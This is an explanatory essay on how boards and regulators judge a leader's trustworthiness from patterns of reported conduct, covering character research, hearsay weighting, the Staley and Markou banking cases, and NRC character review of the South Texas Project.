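# Judging whether a leader can be trusted from a pattern of reported conduct

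## What is pattern-of-conduct evidence, and why are leaders judged by it?

Pattern-of-conduct evidence is a set of reports or records of a person's past behaviour, considered together to judge whether to trust that person. Company boards, regulators and security agencies use it to decide whom to appoint to positions of trust and whether to keep them there. An invented case shows why it is hard to use.

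A chief executive runs a company with four chemical plants. The finance director remembers the chief executive telling lenders that a customer had signed a contract, a week before the customer did. A plant manager has heard from the board's secretary that the chief executive reported an inspection as complete while the inspectors were still on site. The company's lawyer complains that the chief executive credited her with an opinion she never gave. A former assistant describes a memo filed under an earlier date. The head of sales emailed a warning about a faulty batch, got a reply, and later heard the chief executive tell a meeting that no warning had come. Each episode could have an innocent explanation, such as haste or a muddled memory, and none would justify dismissal on its own.

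A chairman who reads all five accounts in one afternoon will find the innocent explanations harder to believe, but it is difficult to say how much harder. All five are informal reports, which are accounts of someone's conduct that no court, tribunal or formal investigation has tested. A report is substantiated when an investigation has found enough evidence for it, and having five informal reports is not in itself equivalent to having a substantiated one.

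The Security Executive Agent (2017), the official who sets the rules for American security clearances, says that adverse information that would not be enough under any single heading can, taken as a whole, support a judgment that someone is untrustworthy or lacks candour. One example is "a pattern of dishonesty or rule violations". The information must be credible, and it counts in the person's favour if a report is unsubstantiated or its source is of doubtful reliability. Officials must also look at the good as well as the bad, an approach that DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), a factsheet from the Pentagon's security agency, calls the whole-person concept. In the case of the chemical company, a file that holds only complaints cannot show how often the chief executive volunteered bad news when hiding it would have been easier.

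### Why several episodes tell more than one

Judging leaders by a pattern of conduct assumes that people behave consistently, which some psychologists and philosophers have doubted. In 1928 Hartshorne and May found that a child's honesty in one situation correlated at only about 0.20 with the same child's honesty in another (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter that reviews the research, reports newer results that show more consistency. Meindl and colleagues tracked college students' honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days in 2015. Behaviour at one point in a day predicted behaviour later that day with correlations between 0.35 and 0.74. When the researchers pooled each student's behaviour over half of the study, it predicted the other half at 0.66 to 0.97. Pooling averages out chance differences between occasions, which is the best general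 reason to prefer five episodes to one. However, the students rated themselves, so part of the consistency may reflect how they saw themselves. The chapter also reports that several acquaintances' ratings of one person's moral character tend to correlate, which is some evidence that colleagues who agree about a leader are seeing something real.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have argued that most people lack character traits that hold across very different situations, though they accept "local" traits that are stable within one kind of situation. Their evidence includes an experiment, recounted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), in which people heard a crash and a scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Critics dispute what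 such experiments show about character. But even if Harman and Doris are right, a leader's record of misleading boards would still be a fair guide to whether they will mislead a board again. Misleading boards and padding expense claims, however, would each be a poor guide to the other. So the episodes worth collecting are those that resemble the conduct an overseer fears.

Asking people how honest they are may be a worse way to judge their honesty than looking at what they did. *How often do you cheat?* describes an experiment that gave participants repeated chances to cheat. Some never cheated and some cheated in every task, but a personality scale meant to measure honesty and humility did not separate the honest participants from the dishonest ones. The experimenters think it plausible that people changed their answers to look good.

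### The kinds of material, ranked

The material in a file like the chairman's varies widely in how directly it shows the conduct. The table lists it from most to least direct.

| Material | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the time (emails, signed letters, minutes) | The person's own words or acts | A selection can mislead |
| First-hand accounts | What a witness saw or heard | Faulty memory, misunderstanding, motive |
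| Earlier findings by a court, regulator or investigator | What someone concluded after testing the evidence | They concern another time and often another setting |
| Second-hand accounts | What a witness told someone else | Each retelling can add errors |
| References | What a former colleague or employer thinks of the person | Opinion more than fact, often from a referee the candidate chose |
| Resignations | That someone chose to leave | Many motives fit |

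Documents come first because their wording can itself be the misconduct. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, approved a letter to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, denying that he had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley's own emails described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The letter and emails showed the contradiction without relying on anyone's memory.

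Indirect evidence can be more reliable than direct evidence, however. A tribunal's finding after hearing both sides usually deserves more weight than one colleague's recollection, even though it is less direct. The Judiciary of England and Wales' guidance for coroners, *Law Sheet No.4 Hearsay Evidence* (2014), states that a document with an unknown author and an obscure origin may carry considerable weight, depending on the circumstances. It also warns that false motives may colour other evidence so strongly that relying on it would be dangerous.

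Section 4 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995, *Considerations relevant to weighing of hearsay evidence*, lists factors for English courts to consider when weighing second-hand accounts in civil cases. They include whether the party using the account could have brought the original speaker to court, whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events, whether the account has passed through several people, and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent. A board can ask the same questions about an informal report. In the invented case, the head of sales has good evidence in the form of an email and a reply. The plant manager's story is second-hand, but the chairman can easily check it by asking the secretary and reading the minutes.

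### Proving an act and judging suitability

The chairman might be trying to find out whether the chief executive did a particular thing, such as backdating the memo, or to decide whether the chief executive should go on running chemical plants. The first question is about past conduct and may lead to punishment, while the second is about protecting people in the future. People often confuse the two. A leader's defenders say that nobody has proved anything, as if that settled who should hold the post, and critics treat a doubt about suitability as a verdict of guilt.

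*General Medical Council v Meadow*, a 2006 English case, concerned a paediatrician whose evidence at a trial had led a disciplinary panel to find misconduct. The court said that fitness-to-practise proceedings exist to protect the public rather than to punish the practitioner, so the panel "looks forward not back". GTC Scotland's *Appendix 2*, a summary of case law from the body that regulates Scottish teachers, includes this passage and its qualification that a panel judging fitness today has to consider how the person acted in the past. Past acts therefore stay relevant as evidence of what the person is likely to do next.

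The regulator made both kinds of decision in the Staley case, a backward-looking fine for the breaches and a forward-looking ban from senior posts. The ban rested on a fit-and-proper test, in which a regulator or firm assesses whether a person has the honesty, competence and financial soundness for a role. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) reports that the Upper Tribunal, in upholding the ban, listed integrity, openness with the regulator and good judgement as "fundamental requirements of senior managers". The case was comparatively easy because the tribunal had a misleading letter in front of it. The invented chief executive's suitability is harder to judge because no single act is beyond dispute.

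Criminal courts are wary of pattern-of-conduct evidence. American rules generally exclude evidence of past wrongs when its only use is to suggest that the accused acted in character. This restriction protects people on trial for a particular act, but it has much less force when the issue is whether someone is suitable for a role, because the decision-maker then has to assess their character.

A chief executive removed to protect others still loses the same salary as one removed as punishment, and probably much of the same reputation. The distinction between protection and punishment is a reason to consider a wider range of evidence, but it doesn't justify handling that evidence carelessly.

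### Why the problem is sharper at the top

A board can check a chief executive's work far less easily than a manager can check a junior employee's, because most of what the board knows about the company comes from the chief executive. Sharpe (2013), in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*, describes the chief executive as the "dominant and often sole source of information" for directors. Independent directors, whom reformers prize for their distance from management, know less about the company than insiders do and so rely more on the chief executive. Sharpe cites a survey in which directors spent an average of sixteen hours a month on board business, including travel. Even Howard Schultz, who had been chief executive of Starbucks until 2000, missed serious strategic errors when he was only its chairman, and later said, "I should have known more." Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*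 adds that most boards meet less than once a month and that chief executives influence the agenda. The academic review *Are boards designed to fail?* disputes the idea that directors are well placed to monitor management.

Sharpe's remedy is to give boards sources of information that the chief executive does not control, such as an ombudsperson or direct access to staff. Informal reports are a crude source of this kind, and for many boards they may be one of the few ways directors learn about the chief executive from someone else.

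This is also why candour matters especially in a leader. Candour here means telling a board or regulator what it needs to know, unprompted and without misleading it. Overseers can still notice when a leader is bad at strategy, but a leader who deceives them damages their ability to notice any other problem. When OpenAI (2023) announced the departure of its chief executive, Sam Altman, it gave as the reason a lack of consistent candour that had hindered the board's work. The central issue in KSL's *The $1 trillion question facing Nvidia and Jensen Huang*, a CNN story of November 2026, was whether Huang had misled the board of the chipmaker Nvidia. Regulators depend on candour too. NRC's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* sets out the American nuclear regulator's longstanding policy that licensees' information be complete and accurate. In the clearance system, refusing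 to give investigators full and truthful answers normally leads to an unfavourable decision, according to the Security Executive Agent.

The chemical company also differs from a chain of shoe shops because some of the harm it can cause is irreversible. If a board misjudges a shoe retailer's chief executive, it can usually replace the person and repair the damage. The damage from a toxic release may be permanent, so waiting for conclusive proof carries its own risk.

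The chief executive also influences who speaks. The people best placed to see the conduct depend on the chief executive for pay, promotion and references. Silence from current staff is therefore weak evidence of good conduct, and many of the reports will probably come from people who have left or are about to, who are also the most likely to hold a grudge.

### The case against relying on reports

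Suppose the head of sales wanted the top job, and the former assistant left after a bad appraisal. Their accounts could still be true, but both facts give the chairman a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. It would be worse if the witnesses had talked. Reports are independent when no shared source, motive or conversation could have produced them all. If the lawyer, the finance director and the assistant compared grievances over dinner, their three reports may amount to only one independent account. An information escrow is one way to try to solve this problem. A third party holds reports and releases them only when a set number name the same person, so witnesses can come forward without first finding each other.

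Good leaders also make enemies by doing their jobs. If a chief executive shuts an unsafe production line, the people who worked on it will complain, and some of them will sincerely remember broken promises. A leader who deals honestly with five hundred colleagues over ten years will also leave a few of them feeling deceived, so five reports from that group are much weaker evidence than five from a management team of eight.

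An accusation can also damage the accused, because a charge such as "manipulative" is almost impossible to disprove and a later clearance may never reach everyone who heard the charge. This damage is the main argument for due process, the procedural protections owed to an accused person, such as notice, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker. Due process also makes the decision more accurate. For example, the chief executive may have a dated draft that fully explains the memo, but can only produce it if told which memo is at issue.

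These objections are strong reasons not to act on untested reports, but weaker reasons to ignore them. Even if the head of sales came forward because of a grudge, that would not explain the email.

### How sure, and at what risk of error

The base rate is how common the conduct is among comparable people. If habitual deceit is rare among chief executives, the chairman should start out doubtful of the accusation and need good evidence to believe it. If habitual deceit is fairly common, the same five accounts should worry the chairman more.

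The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move that starting point. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. An email that flatly contradicts the chief executive has a high ratio because an honest person would seldom leave one. An unexplained resignation has a ratio near one because people leave honest and dishonest bosses alike, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Several modest ratios can combine into a strong case, but only to the extent that the reports are independent.

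Evidence can make an allegation more or less probable, and the standard of proof is how probable it must be before a decision-maker treats it as established. English civil courts ask whether the allegation is more likely than not to be true, while criminal courts require a much higher probability.

Whatever threshold a board sets, it can make two errors. It can remove or bar a trustworthy leader (wrongful removal) or keep an untrustworthy one (wrongful retention). With the same evidence, demanding more certainty before removing a leader makes wrongful removal rarer and wrongful retention more common. Only better evidence reduces both. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison. The American clearance rules instead resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security, so a trustworthy person will sometimes lose a job. Where the chemical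 company's board should set its threshold between these two depends on how much harm each error would do.

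## How do banking regulators decide who is fit to run a bank?

Banking regulators use a fit-and-proper test to decide who may run a bank, and they keep applying it while the person holds the job. In Britain, according to the FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), a bank must be satisfied that someone is fit and proper before it proposes them for a senior post, and the FCA may approve them only if it is satisfied too. The FCA shares the approval of bank chief executives with the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial strength. An unresolved doubt therefore counts against a newcomer, but once someone is in post, the FCA must prove that they broke its rules before it can punish them. The five reports about the chemical company's chief executive might be enough to block that person's appointment to run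 a bank, but too weak to remove them if they already ran one.

### What counts against a candidate

The FCA's three main considerations are honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* lists sixteen matters under the first of these, which vary widely in how thoroughly they have been tested. Many are decisions by an official body, such as a criminal conviction, an adverse finding in a civil case or disqualification as a director. But the FCA also considers ongoing investigations, past interviews by investigators, and criticism that a regulator made in private. Complaints about a person's regulated business count only if they are "justified". Since 1 September 2026 the list has also included findings of bullying or harassment from an employer's own disciplinary process, so a report can now be substantiated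 for this purpose without going to court.

The FCA's list includes dismissal from a job or a position of trust, and resignation at an employer's request. The two used to share one entry. The FCA now separates them and says that the relevance of a resignation depends on the circumstances, such as whether the request arose in a way that casts doubt on the person's honesty. This is a sensible change, because employers ask people to leave for many reasons besides dishonesty.

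The FCA's list of matters it considers includes whether the person has always been "candid and truthful" with regulators. It has no matching entry for candour towards a company's own board, but the FCA says that the list is incomplete and that it will consider all relevant matters.

None of the sixteen factors automatically disqualifies anyone. Even when someone has a criminal conviction, the FCA considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, what the person says about it, whether it is relevant to the role and whether the person has changed.

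### Allegations, small matters and old conduct

When a bank learns something that suggests an employee might not be fit and proper, the FCA's general instruction is only to consider how relevant and important the matter is. The FCA's *Non-Financial Misconduct (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) gives more specific guidance, in force since 1 September 2026, on how firms should treat misconduct such as bullying, harassment and violence, and on when someone's private life bears on their fitness.

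Firms generally don't need to monitor their employees' private lives, but they should look into an allegation about an employee's private life if it would, if true, call the person's fitness into question. They may leave an allegation alone if it is trivial, if they reasonably think it is implausible, or if it would show no material risk of a breach of regulatory standards even if true. The FCA accepts that a firm will often have little power to investigate and will rely on the findings of courts, tribunals and regulators. The firm should still consider what it can reasonably do, such as asking the employee for an explanation, and any investigation must be fair.

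So very little evidence is enough to justify asking about an allegation, but a conclusion requires much more. A chairman who hears that the chief executive misreported an inspection doesn't have to believe the story before asking about it. And because the exemptions apply only to private life, they don't excuse a bank for ignoring a plausible story about conduct at work.

When a firm judges how much a breach of the FCA's conduct rules affects someone's fitness, the FCA says it should consider whether the breach was "repeated or part of a pattern" or a single lapse. The FCA also says that repeated breaches of some other law or standard may raise doubts about whether a person will follow financial rules, even if one such breach would have been irrelevant. Both passages concern breaches the person actually committed, and neither gives a method for weighing several reports of breaches that haven't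 been proved. A bank that wants to combine such reports has to decide for itself whether they are independent and how much weight to give each one.

An older breach can count for less. The FCA tells firms to consider how recent the breach was, whether the person has since had training or otherwise dealt with the cause, and whether they show remorse and understand how serious it was. A breach by a senior manager may be more serious than the same breach by someone junior. Firms should also consider any ill health, disability or life events that may have contributed.

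### How far private life matters

The FCA's conduct rules cover only conduct connected with work, while the fit-and-proper test can also take private conduct into account. Mistreating a relative while working from home will generally fall outside the conduct rules but could still bear on fitness. The FCA warns firms not to assume that people will repeat at work what they do in private. The firm has to see a material risk, not a "remote or speculative" one. Lawful opinions on social media do not in themselves count against anyone, even if they are controversial and upset colleagues.

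This caution fits the research on character fairly well. But the FCA makes an exception for dishonesty, which it regards as "always relevant" wherever it happens, and it says fraud is likely to make a person unfit even when the sums are small. Harman and Doris would object that someone who cheats in one setting may be honest in others. The FCA's position is defensible if "relevant" means only that a firm should look into the dishonesty, but it would be harder to defend if a firm treated a lie told to a neighbour as good evidence of what a banker will tell a regulator.

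Private misconduct can also disqualify someone when there is little or no chance of a repeat, if it is so serious that letting the person work in finance could damage public confidence in the regulatory system. A prison sentence, including a suspended one, will usually be serious enough. The FCA accepts that it is better placed than a firm to judge public confidence.

### Reassessment and references

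The regulator approves only the most senior people. The bank itself must certify that each person in a larger group, whose work could do serious harm, is fit and proper, and under the Financial Services and Markets Act a certificate lasts for no more than a year. The FCA tells firms to assess each person against the job they are actually doing at the time, using an up-to-date job description. Banks must also keep their senior managers under review and notify the FCA if they conclude that it has grounds to withdraw its approval.

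An annual review covers only what the present employer knows, so British rules require a bank to obtain a regulatory reference from everyone who has employed the candidate in the past six years. The former employer must disclose any breach of the conduct rules that it found, any conclusion that the person was not fit and proper, and any disciplinary action that followed. It must disclose serious misconduct however long ago it happened. If it learns something within six years of the person leaving that would have changed the reference, it must update the new employer. These rules make it harder for a banker to resign just before a finding and start afresh elsewhere.

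These references are much better evidence than the ones described earlier, which usually come from referees the candidate chose. But they mostly contain substantiated reports, because employers need not pass on accusations they haven't verified. This protects people from rumour, but it also means that someone with one unresolved complaint at each of five banks can arrive at the sixth with five clean references, and nobody will have seen the complaints together.

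### The letter about Jeffrey Epstein

The Jes Staley case shows what the FCA can do when it has a document to work from. In August 2019, after Jeffrey Epstein's arrest and press reports linking him to Staley, an FCA director called the chairman of Barclays, Nigel Higgins, to ask how the bank had satisfied itself about the relationship. The fullest account of what followed is *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal's decision on Staley's challenge to his fine and ban.

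Barclays replied to the FCA by letter on 8 October 2019, saying that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". The bank's general counsel, Bob Hoyt, drafted the letter, and the tribunal found that an FCA official had asked for a line about the relationship not being close. But Hoyt sent Staley the draft, asked him to make sure the language was fair and accurate, and told him by telephone that this was for him to decide, and Staley said it was fine.

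A month later JPMorgan, where Staley had spent most of his career, told the FCA that American investigations had turned up documents about Staley and Epstein. The FCA compelled the bank to produce them, and received more than 1,200 emails. In January 2015 Staley had compared himself and Epstein to Greek soldiers who stood shoulder to shoulder and "would not flee or break". That April, after lunch on Epstein's island, he wrote "I count u as a deep friend." In October he was updating Epstein on the Barclays board's approval of his appointment. He said their last telephone call was around 29 October, about a month before he started the job. Messages continued to pass through Staley's daughter until February 2017.

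Staley argued that the friendship was only professional and that he wrote warmly to everybody. Higgins supported him, saying that Staley wrote "extraordinarily affectionate emails to lots of people". This mattered because if a man signs all his business emails with declarations of friendship, such a declaration is almost as likely whether or not he is close to the recipient, so its likelihood ratio is near one. The tribunal therefore compared the emails with warm ones that Staley had sent to other contacts, and found none that matched them. It also relied on the fact that he had trusted Epstein with confidential news about his own appointment, which people do not usually share with someone they barely know.

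Staley also argued that the letter addressed only the narrower question of whether he had known about or taken part in Epstein's crimes. The tribunal replied that the statement would still have been untrue. On the second statement, he maintained that "contact" meant meeting in person, but under cross-examination he accepted that it included email and telephone calls.

The FCA accused Staley of recklessness, which here means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The tribunal found it more likely than not that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate and saw the risk that they would mislead the FCA. His side had already conceded that taking the risk was unreasonable if he saw it. Recklessness about the truth of a statement others will rely on is a lack of integrity, even without a finding of dishonesty.

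The ban rested on the letter, not on Staley's general reputation or a pattern of conduct. The FCA never alleged that he had known about Epstein's crimes. The Upper Tribunal accepted that there was no evidence of his acting without integrity at any other time in a long career, and that he seemed to have run Barclays very well. The FCA had also claimed that he was less than candid in its interviews, but the tribunal found the letter sufficient and did not rule on that claim. He had one earlier penalty, a £642,430 fine that, as the FCA notes, it and the Prudential Regulation Authority imposed in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. That case involved no finding about his integrity, and the tribunal used it only to say that a man who had so recently been through enforcement should have taken particular care over what he told the regulator.

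One well-documented false statement therefore outweighed a good record. The case does not show whether several undocumented reports of similar false statements would also have outweighed it.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (23 July 2025) bars Staley from any senior management or "significant influence" role in regulated finance and fines him £1,107,306.92. The FCA calculates such fines from income. The tribunal reduced the original fine of £1,812,800 because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares included in that calculation, not because of how serious the misconduct was.

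The truth came out partly by luck. The FCA had dropped its enquiries because of the letter, and without JPMorgan's documents it would probably have had no reason to resume them. Neither Higgins nor the FCA's official made a note of their call about the wording, so the tribunal had to reconstruct the call from poor memories. Most of the Barclays board did not know that the regulator had asked anything. A senior non-executive director had concluded from a conversation with Staley that the board did not need a briefing. This is the weakness Sharpe described, in which directors depend for information on the person they are meant to check.

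### What a lack of integrity means

Integrity has no strict definition in these cases. The Staley tribunal adopted a summary from an earlier decision, *Seiler*, under which people lack integrity if they have no ethical compass, or if it points them materially in the wrong direction. Examples include recklessness and turning a blind eye to obvious warning signs. What the person knew matters, but the standard is essentially objective, so seeing nothing wrong in their own conduct is no defence. But someone who fails to notice a risk, perhaps through inexperience, is not reckless.

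Markos Markou's case tested how careless a chief executive can be without being punished. He was the chief executive, sole director and owner of a small mortgage broker. In 2021 the FCA withdrew its approval of him, banned him from regulated work and fined him £25,000. It said he had recklessly failed to apply the firm's policies against mortgage fraud, recklessly failed to supervise two advisers, and recklessly let the firm do business when he knew it had no professional indemnity insurance. In 2023 the Upper Tribunal found that he had not been reckless. The FCA called that decision "incorrect and irrational" and appealed.

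In December 2024 the Court of Appeal largely reversed the result in *Markos Markou v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024). The law firm A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision* explains the reasoning in detail. Documents from the time and Markou's own admissions showed that he had known since 12 May 2017 that the firm had no insurance, and that he had told the advisers to carry on with existing cases. No client made a claim, but that was luck and did not make the risk more reasonable. The tribunal had also compared Markou's anti-fraud controls with what was reasonable across the mortgage industry. The judges thought it should have considered what his failure to follow his own firm's controls showed about his fitness to run the firm.

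Markou had also given the regulator and the tribunal inaccurate evidence about the uninsured period, relying on his memory when he could have checked the firm's records. The court held that this too was reckless and indicated a lack of integrity in a senior manager, but it rejected the FCA's complaint about training and supervision. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority (Respondent) v Markou (Appellant)* (2025) records that the Court of Appeal cut the fine to £10,000, and that on 16 June 2025 the Supreme Court refused Markou permission to appeal. The Supreme Court saw no arguable point of law and none of general public importance.

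Boards can learn from *Markou* that a leader can fail the integrity test without setting out to deceive anyone. In the invented case, the chief executive told lenders that a customer had signed a contract, but the customer did not sign until a week later. An accuser could show a lack of integrity by proving that the chief executive knew the customer might not have signed and vouched for the signature anyway, without proving a plan to cheat the lenders. If the chief executive honestly believed the customer had signed and had not seen the risk of being wrong, that would be a good answer to the charge, even if checking would have been easy.

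### Is the test too vague?

Critics of the test can point out that the authorities have often disagreed about it. In *Seiler*, the FCA had concluded that three bank employees lacked integrity, and the tribunal overruled it. A&O Shearman's *UK Upper Tribunal overrules FCA finding that bank employees lacked integrity* notes that there is no specific definition of acting with integrity. In *Markou*, the tribunal and the Court of Appeal reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same man's conduct. A&O Shearman's *Unreasonable FCA investigation* (2024) describes two other people who successfully challenged their bans, after which the courts ordered the FCA to pay some of their costs. Executives can fairly complain that they have to guess how the FCA, the tribunal and the Court of Appeal will each interpret "integrity".

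The FCA replies that nobody could write a complete list of relevant matters in advance, and it is right. A closed list would also encourage people to misbehave in ways it left out. The disagreements were also partly about facts. In *Markou*, an important question was when he knew that the insurance had gone, and a tighter definition of integrity would not have settled that. Still, a vague test does more harm when the evidence is weak. Staley knew which two sentences he had to defend, but a candidate whom colleagues call "slippery" has no specific claim to answer, and an open-ended test makes it easy for the person judging them to act on dislike.

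It is hard to tell how often the test stops anyone, because a count of formal refusals would miss candidates whom banks decided not to propose or withdrew after a discouraging conversation with the regulator. The FCA says that it may discuss a candidate's fitness informally with the bank while an application is open. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the test is lax, or that it discourages unsuitable people before they apply. Untested reports could also do the most damage at the informal stage, since a candidate who drops out quietly has no decision to appeal against.

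### The euro area and the United States

The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses the directors of the largest banks in the euro area. Its December 2021 guide has five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time for the job, and the suitability of the board as a whole. Both pending and concluded legal proceedings can count. Banks must report new facts that might affect a director's suitability, such as the opening of an investigation, and the ECB then decides whether to reassess the director. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority similarly has a list of matters it expects to be told about, including investigations.

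The joint guidelines that European banking and markets regulators issued in 2021 come closer to endorsing pattern-of-conduct evidence than the British guidance does. Assessors are to presume that a director is of good repute unless there are objective and demonstrable grounds to think otherwise, but they are also to consider the cumulative effect of minor incidents. Minor incidents can therefore add up to a reason for refusal, as long as there is demonstrable evidence for each.

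The European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority consulted from 25 February to 25 May 2026 on revisions to their 2021 guidelines, which apply until the revised ones enter into force (EBA, 2026). The draft covers authorities' mandatory assessments of chief financial officers and heads of control functions at large institutions. It also includes guidance on identifying reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, which is a lower bar than proof. The regulators also want to standardise the questionnaire that banks submit.

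American law is less open-ended. To remove a bank officer under section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a federal banking agency has to establish three things. The officer must have broken the law, engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty. The conduct must have harmed the bank or its depositors, threatened to harm them, or benefited the officer. And it must have involved personal dishonesty, or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety and soundness. An accused officer therefore has a much clearer case to answer than under a test of "integrity". But an agency could find it hard to act on a letter like the one about Epstein unless it could also show who suffered or gained from the conduct. When a bank is in trouble, the agencies have something closer to the British test and can veto a new director or senior executive on grounds of competence,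 experience, character or integrity.

In 2025 the federal agencies began removing "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity poses to a bank, from their supervision. Critics had accused examiners of using it to press banks into dropping customers in lawful but unpopular businesses. The change should have little effect on judgements of individuals, since a bad reputation was never a ground for removal under section 8(e). It may matter more in informal supervision. An examiner who hears several troubling stories about a chief executive can no longer raise them simply as a threat to the bank's reputation, and will have to explain what they suggest about how the person runs the bank.

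## How do nuclear regulators judge character and trustworthiness?

Under American law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, considers whether a company has the character to hold a licence. The company must then decide whether each person who works in the plant without an escort is trustworthy. The NRC licenses control-room operators individually, but it does not approve a power company's chief executive by name, as the FCA does a bank's. It considers a chief executive's conduct mainly as evidence about the company.

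### What the law means by character

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lists "the character of the applicant" among the things the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may ask about, along with technical and financial qualifications. Neither the Act nor the NRC's regulations define character. The NRC's lawyers suggested a meaning in the *NRC Staff Memorandum on Standards for Evaluating Managerial Competence and Corporate Character* (1981), written for a dispute over two reactors in Texas. They cited the US Supreme Court's warning, in a 1957 case about admission to the bar, that "good moral character" was ambiguous enough to become a "dangerous instrument" for arbitrary refusals. A second case from the same year suggested that a trait should count only if it has a rational connection to the licensed activity.

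Truthfulness easily meets that test because the NRC cannot inspect every weld and relies on companies' own records. The lawyers also borrowed from broadcasting law the principle that concealing a fact often matters more than the fact itself. A company that hides something minor gives the regulator a reason to doubt everything else it files. The applicant has the burden of proof, so unresolved doubts count against it, as they do against a newcomer to banking.

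### The South Texas Project

Houston Lighting & Power began building two reactors near Bay City, Texas, in 1975, with Brown & Root as designer and builder. Over about six years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out more than seventy inspections and investigations and issued more than forty notices of failings, according to *Houston Lighting & Power Company, et al* (1985), a decision by the NRC's internal appeal board. A special investigation that ended in February 1980 found twenty-two breaches of NRC requirements and substantiated allegations that people on the site had harassed and intimidated quality inspectors.

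*NRC Staff's Proposed Opinion, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (Gutierrez, 1982) reports that the investigators found badly trained staff, pressure to keep to schedule, poor methods of laying concrete and two apparently false statements in Houston's safety report. The NRC proposed a $100,000 penalty and ordered the company to show why safety-related construction should not stop. Houston accepted most of the findings and paid.

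A local group, Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, asked for a hearing on the order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) refused, but in its decision, CLI-80-32, it told the three-member licensing board already considering Houston's application to operate the plant to rule early on the company's character and competence. The commissioners said that either "abdication of responsibility" or "abdication of knowledge" could be enough on its own to deny a licence. The day after the decision, the commission's chairman, John Ahearne, told Congress that Houston's senior managers had taken too little part in quality assurance to protect the inspectors from outside pressure (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Government Regulation and Construction of Nuclear Powerplants*, 1981).

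Under CLI-80-32, a company could lose its licence for "abdication of knowledge" if its managers had not bothered to find out what the builder was doing. This is stricter than the British banking test, under which someone who fails to notice a risk through inexperience is not reckless.

### How the licensing board defined character

In a decision published in March 1984, the licensing board began with a dictionary definition of character as a mixture of good moral qualities (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984). It then counted only traits that showed whether Houston was willing and likely to observe the NRC's health and safety standards. The board therefore looked at how truthful Houston had been, how it had responded to faults, and whether it had kept responsibility for the work and tried to stay informed.

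The board treated character and competence as separate requirements, although Houston and the NRC's lawyers had both argued that the two could not be separated. Competence meant having the knowledge, skill and organisation to build and run the plant, and character included the likelihood that the company would use them. A company had to meet both requirements, so even a highly skilled one would fail if it was unwilling to follow its own safety programme.

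The citizens' group wanted the NRC's licensing board to assess Houston's foresight, judgment, perception, resolve, integrity and values. The board found these qualities too broad to help. It also noticed that the group had used the same incidents under several headings, and had counted one manager's abilities against Houston's foresight, judgment, perception and values. Such repeated counting is a danger with pattern-of-conduct evidence because it can make a case look stronger without adding any facts.

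The board found no basis "at this time" for concluding that Houston lacked the character or competence to receive a licence. It blamed the company's record mostly on inexperience, which it treated as a weakness of competence. Reis and Pirfo (1984) defended that conclusion for the NRC's staff in *NRC Staff's Brief in Response to Brief of Intervenor CCANP on Appeal*. They pointed out that in one case, Houston had been the first to find falsified construction records and had reported them to the NRC. That is useful evidence of candour, because a company that wanted to deceive its regulator would have been much less likely to report them.

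Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the harassment. The board noted that the inspectors had kept inspecting despite being harassed. But Sinkin, Jordan and colleagues (1984), who represented the citizens' group, denied in *Brief on Appeal from Partial Initial Decision* that inexperience could explain the harassment, and they were surely right. Nobody needs to have built a reactor to know that inspectors should be able to work without threats. Harassment also does more damage than most faults, because it discourages the people who would report the others. It would be weaker evidence against Houston's character if its managers had not known about it and had acted once they did, but CLI-80-32 had made not knowing a potential ground for refusal too.

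The group also argued that Houston's inexperience was partly a choice, since it could have spent more on experienced people. Reis and Pirfo replied that the group had cited no evidence for this. But Ahearne's evidence to Congress gives the group's claim some support. He said the project's pay had apparently been too low, so welders trained there and then left for better-paid jobs.

### Do only deliberate false statements count?

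The two suspect statements in Houston's safety report concerned how the builders had laid and tested the soil packed around the plant's structures. The licensing board found that most of what Houston had written was accurate at the time, and that the builders later departed from it. Some of the work had already gone wrong before Houston filed the report, but the company had not known. The board therefore treated the problem as a failure to follow specified procedures, not as a lie.

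Sinkin and colleagues read this as a ruling that only deliberate falsehoods could reflect on character, and they objected to it. They accepted that an honest mistake does not show dishonesty, but argued that it may show carelessness, and that a company that carelessly gives its regulator false information about safety may be unfit to run a reactor. They added that Houston's ignorance was the kind of failure to stay informed that the commissioners had said could be disqualifying.

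Reis and Pirfo replied that the board had made no such ruling. It had judged Houston's honesty on all the evidence, including many times when the company had been open with the NRC, and had declined to treat every error as a defect of character. They added that the board had separately considered whether Houston kept itself informed, and had found real inadequacies but attributed them to inexperience.

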